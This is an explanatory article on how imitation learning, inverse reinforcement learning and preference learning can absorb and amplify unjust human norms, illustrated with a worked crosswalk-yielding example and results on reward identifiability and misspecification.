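# Learning values from human demonstrations that encode unjust norms

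## Three ways machines learn values from people

In value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, a machine learns its standards of conduct from people rather than from rules written by a programmer. People may drive a car while a computer records what they do, sort job applications, or say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. A learning algorithm uses these records to infer a way of acting or a goal to pursue. Drivers and employers sometimes treat one group of people worse than another, and a machine that learns from them can learn to do the same.

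In a hypothetical example, pedestrians from two groups, A and B, wait at a crosswalk in otherwise equal situations, with the same traffic and weather. Drivers yield to group A 60% of the time and to group B 40% of the time. Researchers have measured real yielding in field experiments, but these invented numbers are simple enough to follow by hand through the main learning methods.

Each recorded encounter is a demonstration, consisting of the situation the driver faced and the action the driver took. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. The drivers' policy at this crosswalk is to yield with probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A reward function is a numerical score for situations and actions that represents what an agent wants. We can find the drivers' policy by counting how often they yield, but we have to infer their reward function.

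### Why developers learn from people

A programmer could write the rule "yield to everyone at a crosswalk", and for this one crosswalk that would be the better solution. Driving as a whole is harder to specify, because a reward function for it has to put numbers on progress, travel time, collisions, the law, fuel, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car, and combine them in a single score.

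Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well specialists had managed this. They took reward functions from published research and compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate the comparison for nine functions. Seven gave the crash the higher score, which can happen when a function rewards distance and penalizes collisions too lightly. None of the nine set a safety standard higher than the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The functions came from research projects, one of which used a racing video game, so the result does not apply to cars on the market. Still, the people who wrote the functions knew the field and had only one task to describe.

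Human values in general are harder to describe than driving. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) attributes this partly to "countless preferences intertwined with unarticulated and subconscious desires". But people can often show what they can't put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Some researchers hope to teach machines ethics in the same way. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) presents demonstrations as an easier way to define the norms a system should follow, without experts having to engineer them. That hope is reasonable where the demonstrators behave well, which they don't at the crosswalk.

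### Copying the action

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict what the human did in a given situation. For policies that output probabilities, the training procedure in *Physical AI* minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. If the policy assigned probability p to the action the human took, the loss for that example is −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1 and very large when p is close to 0.

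Let q be the probability with which the machine yields to group A. Drivers yield to A in 60% of cases, so the average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The same calculation for group B gives 0.4. Successful training therefore makes the machine reproduce the 60/40 split. Most people would call it an improvement to yield to everybody nine times in ten. But if the two groups are equally common, that policy has an average loss of 1.20, against 0.67 for the policy that copies the split, so it is much worse by the only measure that training uses.

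Deleting the group label from the data may not help. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) points out that a robot which learns to move among people from human demonstrations can infer gender from other information, even if nobody supplies gender as an input. A car's cameras still record the pedestrian after the label is deleted. The machine would learn the average behavior, and yield to everyone half the time, only if nothing in the input revealed the group.

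The car's behavior also depends on how engineers run the finished policy. If the car picks actions at random according to the learned probabilities, it yields to about 60% of pedestrians from A and 40% from B, as the drivers did. If it always takes the most likely action, it yields to every pedestrian from A and none from B.

### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish asking how an expert does a task, as in direct imitation, from asking why, as in IRL. IRL is attractive because an inferred goal generalises better to new situations than copied behaviour does. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that learns from an expert how to cross a city quickly. If it copies the expert,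 it learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at intersections the expert never visited. If it infers the reward, it may find that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can then look for such roads anywhere.

To get from actions to wants, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. It could assume that they always take the best action. Then drivers who sometimes yield and sometimes drive on in the same situation (the algorithm treats them all as one agent) must be indifferent between the two, and IRL would find no preference for A over B at all. Many algorithms allow for noise instead. The model that *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular of the noisy kind is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the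 exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′)).

R(a) is the reward of action a, and the sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available to the person. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. The choice is random at β = 0, and it approaches perfect rationality as β grows. When actions have later consequences, their long-run value replaces the immediate reward.

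At the crosswalk there are two actions, yielding and driving on. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so one can set the reward for driving on to zero, and β to 1 for convenience. Dividing the probability of yielding by the probability of driving on then leaves exp(R(yield)), and taking logarithms gives

R(yield to A) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

R(yield to B) = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

Before rounding, the gap between them is 0.81. The algorithm has inferred that drivers want to yield to people from A and want not to yield to people from B, with a penalty of 0.81 for belonging to group B. It treats the decency of drivers who did stop for someone from B as random error.

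IRL normally goes on to find the policy that maximises the inferred reward. Driving on scores 0, while yielding scores 0.41 when someone from A is waiting and −0.41 when someone from B is waiting, so the machine always yields to A and never to B. A gap of 20 percentage points among the drivers has become a gap of 100 in the machine, and the result would have been the same if the drivers had yielded to A 51% of the time and to B 49%. Changing β doesn't alter this. With β = 2, both rewards halve but keep their signs, and here the policy depends only on the signs.

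This amplification depends on the machine maximising reward and on the two rates lying on opposite sides of one half. A machine that instead picked its actions at random by the Boltzmann formula, with the same β, would return to 60/40. If drivers yielded to A 90% of the time and to B 60% of the time, both rewards would be positive, 2.20 and 0.41, and the maximising machine would yield to everybody. The reward for yielding to B would still be lower, however, and this could matter when yielding conflicted with another goal. If the machine also received a penalty of 1.00 for the time lost by stopping, it would stop for A and drive past B.

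A developer would find it hard to catch the penalty by inspecting the reward, since learned rewards are generally not tied to particular human values, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. The developer would see a negative number attached to some features of the scene, with nothing to mark it as prejudice. Because a reward function can be reused in new settings, the penalty would carry over to streets where no demonstrator drove.

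### Asking people to choose

Preference learning infers a reward function from people's choices between two or more options. Raters can compare two options without performing the task themselves, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that choosing the better one is often far easier than giving each a well-calibrated score. Chatbot developers rely on this method. They collect choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model (a network that scores answers) on those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

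The usual formula for pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y to y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose raters watch pairs of video clips from the crosswalk. Both clips in a pair show the same pedestrian, but the car stops in one and drives on in the other. If the raters share the drivers' habits, they might prefer the stop in 60% of the pairs with a pedestrian from A and 40% of the pairs with a pedestrian from B. Solving the formula for the score for stopping minus the score for driving on gives ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for A and −0.41 for B, as before. A machine that maximises this score again stops for everyone from A and no one from B.

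Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that whenever scores exist that fit the pattern of choices, the best-fitting scores reproduce the observed shares exactly. Fitting does not favour a fairer score over a less fair one. If 40% of raters want the car to stop for someone from B, the scores are fitted to match that 40%.

The two methods agree because, with only two options, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 becomes the Bradley–Terry formula once the numerator and denominator are divided by exp(r(y)). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this connection to bring many kinds of human feedback into one framework. It treats a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown, and a comparison as a choice between two.

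However, a driver decides in traffic, within a second or so, while a rater sits in front of a screen with the question spelled out. Some people who would drive past a pedestrian from B might well disapprove of someone else doing it. So the assumption that raters split 60/40 like the drivers is the weakest part of this version of the example, and only evidence about real raters can settle whether it holds.

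### Unjust norms, local norms and mistakes

An unjust norm is a regular practice that treats people worse for reasons that do not justify it, such as race. Londoño and colleagues similarly call a bias unfair when there is no valid reason for the different treatment. A developer may also regret copying behavior that is not unjust. The crosswalk example involves an unjust norm because the situations differ only by group. The same is true in hiring when an employer invites fewer applicants whose names suggest a minority background, although their applications are otherwise identical.

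A local norm is a practice common in one community and absent or condemned in another. At a T junction with no lights or signs, drivers in much of continental Europe give way to any vehicle coming from the right. In the United States and Australia, the driver who is turning gives way to traffic going straight. Neither rule wrongs anybody, and each works as long as everyone nearby follows it, but a machine that learned the European rule and followed it in Australia would be dangerous. Recruiters may likewise expect a one-page résumé in one country and a longer one in another. Other local norms are less clear-cut. In Pittsburgh, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left ahead of them, which is courteous but illegal.

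A person who makes a plain mistake fails by their own standards. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar rental car brakes too late and rolls through the crosswalk, or a recruiter rejects an applicant after overlooking the second page of a résumé. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions a similar case from robotics, in which a person who doesn't know the controls of a robotic arm steers it badly and the robot infers the wrong goal.

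These cases need different remedies. A local norm is worth keeping, provided the machine also learns where it applies. Random mistakes tend to average out as the data grow, but systematic ones, such as a habit of undervaluing what happens later, do not. With an unjust norm, a million more encounters at the crosswalk would only measure the 60 and the 40 more precisely. A developer who wants the machine to do better has to reject something that people do regularly and may even intend. To do that, the developer needs to know which kind of case it is, and may not be able to tell from the record of who stopped for whom. A parked van that hid the kerb where people from B usually wait could produce the same 60/40 split even if the drivers had no prejudice.

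## What observed choices reveal about the reward behind them

In the parked van case, two explanations fit the same record of who stopped for whom. Inverse reinforcement learning faces this problem in general. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Identifiability depends partly on how people turn what they want into what they do. The mathematical results below assume that the observer knows how people do this, or has a nearly correct model of it. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour.

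### Many rewards fit one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. In their setting a person moves through states, such as "pedestrian waiting ahead", and each action leads to new states with certain probabilities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of a reward for every step of delay. Suppose an observer knows all of this, sees the person's complete policy π, and knows that it is optimal. Ng and Russell's theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016) restate in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the test for whether a reward R could lie behind the policy. It could if and only if, for every action a,

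(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward a person can expect from there by following π. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action a. So the test requires that no action in any state lead to a higher expected next-state value than the action the person chose.

If R is zero everywhere, all prospects are equal and every policy is optimal, so no amount of data can rule out a driver who wants nothing. Many other, more plausible rewards also fit the data, because a range of rewards can satisfy the same inequalities. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large reward values. This method selects a reward, but the selection depends on the researcher's rule and adds no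 information about the driver.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes what anyone does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the all-zero reward in it because that reward is compatible with any behaviour. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

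Their example is an animal in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The animal may be attracted only to x, or it may also be slightly attracted to a second square, y, that happens to lie on a shortest path. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the animal heads for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, then y has value, and the experimenter can estimate that value from the distances.

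An experimenter with complete control of the environment would need few such trials. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. It then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and narrows down the odds at which the preference flips. With d states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). Amin and Singh call such control unrealistic, and nobody can rebuild a city this way, but using only one environment can leave large errors. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square was above 5.

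These proofs concern people who always act optimally. For people whose choices are partly random, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, recovers the reward up to a constant. Both results assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes.

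### Moving reward from one step to another

A less obvious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. This operation is called potential shaping. It pays people in advance for reaching a state and takes the payment back when they leave.

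Suppose a courier is always at either a depot or a shop, with γ = 0.9. The courier earns 1 for each trip from the depot to the shop and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the depot has potential 0 and the shop has potential 10.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to shop | 1 | 10 |
| Shop to depot | 0 | −10 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at shop | 0 | −1 |

Under the shaped reward, a round trip from the depot is still worth 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, even though the reward seems to describe someone who loves arriving at the shop and hates leaving it. Every plan that starts at the shop is worth 10 points less than before, so the plans keep their order. The courier goes back and forth forever under either reward, so we can never learn which one is correct by watching the courier.

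The same operation can hide a prejudice from someone reading the learned rewards. At the crosswalk, the reward for yielding to a pedestrian from group B was −0.41. If the state "stopped for someone from B" is given a suitable potential, the reward for stopping becomes zero and a slightly larger penalty appears on the next step, when the car drives off. A developer who checked only the reward for stopping would find nothing wrong, but the car would still drive past people from B. To detect the prejudice, the developer has to compare the total value of stopping with that of driving past.

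### What three models of behaviour leave open

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible under the three models of behaviour that IRL most often uses. The first is optimality. The second is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always. The third is maximal causal entropy, in which people get a bonus for keeping their behaviour random and so favour plans that still work after a slip. For example, they might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several tight connections.

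Boltzmann and maximum-entropy behaviour leave the reward ambiguous in two ways: it can change by potential shaping, and it can be divided differently among an action's possible outcomes. If a driver brakes on ice and may either stop or slide, an observer can infer the average reward of braking but not how that average divides between stopping and sliding. Optimal behaviour leaves much more ambiguity, since it is consistent with any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best in every state.

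The random choices help because their frequencies carry information. A driver who always takes the best action reveals only that yielding to A is better than driving on, but one who yields 60% of the time also reveals how much better, if β is known. Skalse and Abate prove that all the rewards compatible with Boltzmann or maximum-entropy behaviour rank every policy in the same order as long as the environment stays the same, so it does not matter which of them the algorithm finds. Rewards compatible with optimal behaviour agree on the best policies but, except in the simplest case, not on the order of the rest. That could matter if, for example, a new traffic law ruled out the best policy and the machine had to choose another.

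These guarantees fail in a new environment. Suppose a developer trains a delivery robot on the shaped reward from the courier example, with γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. The robot still receives −10 for leaving the shop but gives less weight to the reward of 10 that follows, so its best plan is to drive to the shop once and stay there, receiving −1 per step. A robot with the original reward would keep delivering. A larger potential makes the problem worse. If the shop has a potential of 100, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to end the deliveries.

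Changing the way actions lead to outcomes can do as much damage. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a slippery grid, where a move to the right takes it right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these outcomes, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The move earns an average of 1 point under both, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor the robot always goes straight, so the same move earns 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

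To measure such differences, Skalse and Abate devised a distance between reward functions that ignores rescaling and the two harmless kinds of ambiguity. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that as soon as the discount factor or the effects of actions differ between training and use, however slightly, some pairs of rewards that fit the training behaviour equally well are at distance 1 in the new setting. (For the discount factor, this needs an environment in which actions make some difference.)

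This concerns the worst reward an algorithm could choose. A method that favours simple rewards might never choose a reward that takes 100 points from a courier for leaving a shop. Skalse and Abate allow that if the true reward is likely to be simple, and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, then guarantees need to hold only among simple rewards. But the belief that the true reward is simple needs a justification that the observed behaviour can't provide.

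### When the assumed model is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the person behaves exactly as the algorithm's model describes. Real people don't, and researchers call this mismatch misspecification. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how far a person can depart from each model of behaviour before the inferred reward leads to the wrong policy.

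An algorithm that assumes people act optimally can infer the wrong reward if they depart from optimal behavior at all. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the correct best policy as long as people take every available action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. But it ranks all policies correctly only if people follow the Boltzmann formula and any error is limited to β, the parameter for how strongly they favor better actions. An algorithm that uses the maximum-entropy model likewise gets the full ranking right only if any error is limited to the weight it puts on randomness.

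Drivers at the crosswalk stop for pedestrians from B 40% of the time. If they would rather stop but are usually too hurried or inattentive to do so, they violate the condition that people take the best action most often, and the algorithm wrongly infers that they prefer not to stop. If they stopped 55% of the time, it would correctly infer that they prefer to stop, even with a poor model of their inattention.

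None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what people think their actions will do. Both errors are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. No constant discount factor reproduces that pattern. People may also misjudge the effects of their actions, as when a driver misjudges how fast a pedestrian walks. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but in 2024 they proved that this isn't guaranteed. However small the error in the discount factor, no general bound on the error in the reward can be tighter than half the maximum distance between two rewards.

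They also found that small changes in behaviour can produce large changes in the inferred reward. This holds for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, but their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and they expect such people to be rare. Drivers at a crosswalk might often be almost indifferent. If they yield to B 51% of the time, the inferred reward for yielding is 0.04. A rainy week could lower the rate to 49%, which would change the inferred reward to −0.04 and make a reward-maximising machine switch from always stopping for B to never stopping.

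### A more hopeful result

Hong and colleagues studied the same worry and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, the numbers that define the reward function. They also assumed that one reward fits the data better than any other, which sets aside the ambiguity described earlier.

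Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a counterexample for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a human whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with an error more than half the largest possible. This human departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might be far more likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees than by 12.30, purely because 12.31 is in the data set. Such narrow peaks hardly affect the overall divergence between human and model, but they can completely change which reward best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider people like this unlikely, which seems right.

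Their second theorem excludes such peaks by requiring both the human and the model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate got even better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence, where c measures how strongly the condition holds, so better models of people give tighter bounds on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, although it sounds mild.

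The bound can also be very loose. When a person's discount factor γ differs from the one the model assumes, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence grows quickly as the two discount factors approach 1. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 in size and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of up to 3.6. For comparison, the divergence between yielding 60% of the time and 40% of the time is 0.08. The theorem guarantees that the error shrinks along with the mistake in γ, but at these values it rules out very little.

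Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On small grids, simulated people tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could settle for a nearer square worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In both cases the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the divergence was small. The team then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players handled gravity poorly and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate them. The estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards these players.

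In each of these tests the algorithm had to find a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. That is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a wrong human model, but it means the algorithm could not mistake one feature for another. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward for this reason. They also object to squared distance, because a reward and its exact opposite are close by that measure if both are small. If drivers' true reward for yielding to B at the crosswalk is 0.04 and the algorithm infers −0.04, the squared error is only 0.0064, yet the resulting machine does the opposite of what the drivers want. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

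The two sets of theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what an algorithm can guarantee for every reward a person might have, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average when people behave smoothly and the reward is identifiable. The second question is probably more useful for a robot learning where to land. The first matters for discrimination because group membership tends to be correlated with many other factors in ordinary data about how people treat each other.

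### Group or neighbourhood

Suppose that in the city where the crosswalk data come from, everyone from group A lives in districts with wide streets, everyone from group B lives in districts with narrow streets, and people cross the road only near home. Drivers yield to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, as before. A learning algorithm describes the reward for yielding as

R(yield) = 0.41 − u (if the pedestrian is from B) − v (if the street is narrow).

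The data require u + v = 0.81 and nothing more. Drivers may be prejudiced against B, or they may dislike stopping in narrow streets, where it is hard to see and another car may be close behind. They may also be influenced by both. All these rewards assign the same probability to every observation, so more data from this city would not favour one over another. In a second city, where both groups live everywhere, they come apart:

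| Who is waiting, and where | R(yield), all on group | R(yield), all on neighbourhood | R(yield), split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide street | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| B, narrow street | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| B, wide street | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| A, narrow street | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |

Driving on scores 0, so a car that maximises the first reward never stops for anyone from B, wherever they are. With the second reward, it stops for everybody on wide streets and nobody on narrow ones. With the third, stopping and driving on score the same in the last two cases, so the choice depends on some detail of the software. A developer who tested the three cars in the first city would see them behave identically.

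This ambiguity is not one of those that Skalse and Abate found harmless in an unchanged environment. They assume that every state can occur and that the observer knows what people do in each one. Here, nobody has seen how drivers treat a pedestrian from B on a wide street.

The algorithm will still return one answer, but how it splits the 0.81 between u and v is not evidence about the drivers. If it penalises the squares of u and v, as many fitting methods do, it splits the 0.81 evenly. If it penalises their absolute sizes, which is meant to favour simpler explanations, every split with no negative part gets the same penalty, and the result may depend on where the computation started.

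The second reward doesn't include group membership, but whether it is fair depends on why drivers don't stop on narrow streets. If they can't see the kerb, the car may have learned something sensible about sightlines, or a bad habit that endangers everyone there equally. But in any city where B mostly lives on narrow streets, the car will still stop less often for people from B.

In real data the overlap is rarely complete, but a small number of exceptions allows only rough separate estimates of u and v. If 10,000 encounters include 50 with a pedestrian from B on a wide street, the drivers' yielding rate in that situation is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Nearly all of the other encounters only make the estimate of u + v more precise.

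Researchers could settle the matter with the equivalent of Amin and Singh's second maze, by sending pedestrians from both groups to the same crosswalk and watching the same drivers. Adding recordings from another city is a weaker substitute, because it works only if drivers there want the same things. If the norm in the second city is to stop for everyone on wide streets, an algorithm that pools the two data sets could mistake a difference between cities for a difference between groups.

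## Why behaviour alone cannot separate prejudice from mistake

Suppose researchers send pedestrians from groups A and B to the same crosswalk, and the same drivers yield to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time. Sightlines and street width can't explain the difference, so the drivers must be responding to the group itself. A developer who wants to learn what the drivers value still has to find out why they do this. The drivers might dislike people from B or hold a false belief about them. They might also want to stop for everyone but fail to when they are in a hurry. A machine should learn something different in each case, but the record of the drivers' behaviour would be the same.

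### Three readings of one gap

To three decimals, the reward inferred earlier was 0.405 for yielding to A and −0.405 for yielding to B, a gap of 0.81.

That inference assumed that drivers know the facts and make only random errors. On this first reading, dislike explains the whole gap, and the machine stops only for A.

Now suppose drivers care about only two things, whoever is waiting. Stopping costs them time, which they value at 1.62. Driving on when the pedestrian steps out costs 4.05, for the fright and the risk of a collision. The value of yielding rather than driving on is then

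4.05 × (chance that the pedestrian steps out) − 1.62.

Drivers who believe the chance of stepping out is 0.5 for people from A and 0.3 for people from B again value yielding at 0.405 for A and −0.405 for B. If both groups in fact step out half the time, the drivers are wrong about B. A machine with the drivers' reward and the correct chance, which it could estimate from its own recordings, values yielding at 0.405 for everybody and always stops. But if both groups step out 30% of the time, the drivers are wrong about A, and the corrected machine stops for nobody. Correcting the belief makes treatment equal in both cases, but people from B benefit only in the first.

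In the third reading, the gap comes from the planner, the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour. Drivers value yielding at 1 for everyone, but haste lowers the value that guides their choice by 0.595 for pedestrians from A and by 1.405 for pedestrians from B, which again leaves 0.405 and −0.405. (Whether haste increases bias is a question for experiments.) A machine is not affected by haste, so it acts on the full value of 1 and stops for everyone.

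| Why drivers yield less to B | Value of yielding to A and to B, without the error | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike people from B | 0.405 and −0.405 | Stops for A only |
| They wrongly think B rarely steps out | 0.405 and 0.405 | Stops for everyone |
| They wrongly think A often steps out | −0.405 and −0.405 | Stops for no one |
| They slip in haste | 1 and 1 | Stops for everyone |

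The explanation matters when the machine is meant to pursue the drivers' goals better than they do, rather than copy their behaviour. A goal that includes a prejudice also raises the question of whether a machine should serve it.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem in the crosswalk example is general. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality, biases and slips. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in the proof already knows the environment and the complete policy, and so would learn nothing from watching for longer.

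Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions and few planners. For example, a driver who never stops for people from B could still adore them, given a perverse enough planner.

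When the observer knows how people plan, new environments can reduce the ambiguity, as in Amin and Singh's maze. They need not help here, because whatever a person does in the second maze, some planner accounts for it. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The same gap appears if we try to weigh reward functions by their probability. We would need to know how likely the behaviour is under each one:

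P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Someone has to supply P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation.

Regret is the usual measure of how badly a machine does when it acts on the wrong reward. It is the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the machine's policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that, for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

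A single encounter at the crosswalk shows where the half comes from. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when yielding is worth 1, driving on is worth −1, and the machine drives on. A machine that always yields risks the same regret, since the true values could be the other way round. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average while the best policy earns 1, so its regret is 1 in either case, half the maximum, and no policy has a better worst case. The bound concerns the worst reward function that fits the behaviour, and under the theorem every reward function fits, so the bound does not predict how a machine would do in practice.

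### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A planner that ignores its own goals looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, and some very strange explanations count as simple by this measure.

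Their proof uses policies without randomness, so the example here is a driver who always stops for people from A and never for people from B. In the first of three degenerate pairs, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner returns the driver's policy regardless, so the driver wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the driver does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This driver is perfectly rational and drives past people from B because doing so is the goal. In the third, the reward is −1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so the driver takes each action despite hating it.

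A machine that adopted the first reward would have no reason to choose one action over another. It would copy the driver exactly if it adopted the second, and if it adopted the third it would stop for everyone from B and drive past everyone from A.

These pairs are simple because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, since a program that describes the pair can output the policy just by applying p to R. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the minimum complexity.

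Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the opposite reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function the way p treats its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the counterpart fits the behaviour equally well, and its description is only two minus signs longer. If the sensible explanation is that drivers want to stop for everyone and sometimes fail to, the counterpart is that they want to stop for no one and stop only by mistake.

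These comparisons of length depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of every shortest program by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. A preference for simplicity would then find the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which turning any pair into a degenerate pair or into its opposite adds at most c to the length. They leave the size of c to intuition, but ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop. The first theorem holds in any language, and the degenerate pairs and the twin exist in any language,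 so the choice of language can affect only how simplicity ranks them.

Even a small c can make one twin much more probable than the other. In the standard version of this approach, each additional bit of program halves the prior probability, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. But which twin is shorter again depends on the language, so program length is a poor basis for deciding what drivers want.

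The argument that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and can change their minds. This makes it plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well contain something like a real planner and a real goal. In that case the sensible pair could be slightly simpler than the degenerate ones. Even then, negating both its planner and its goal would give a pair that produces the same behaviour and is almost as simple.

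Physicists can tolerate this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same result, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but engineers could use either and get the same bridge. Observing the drivers likewise can't change the relative odds of two explanations that predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters for a car that serves the inferred goal, because the car would stop for people from B under only one of them.

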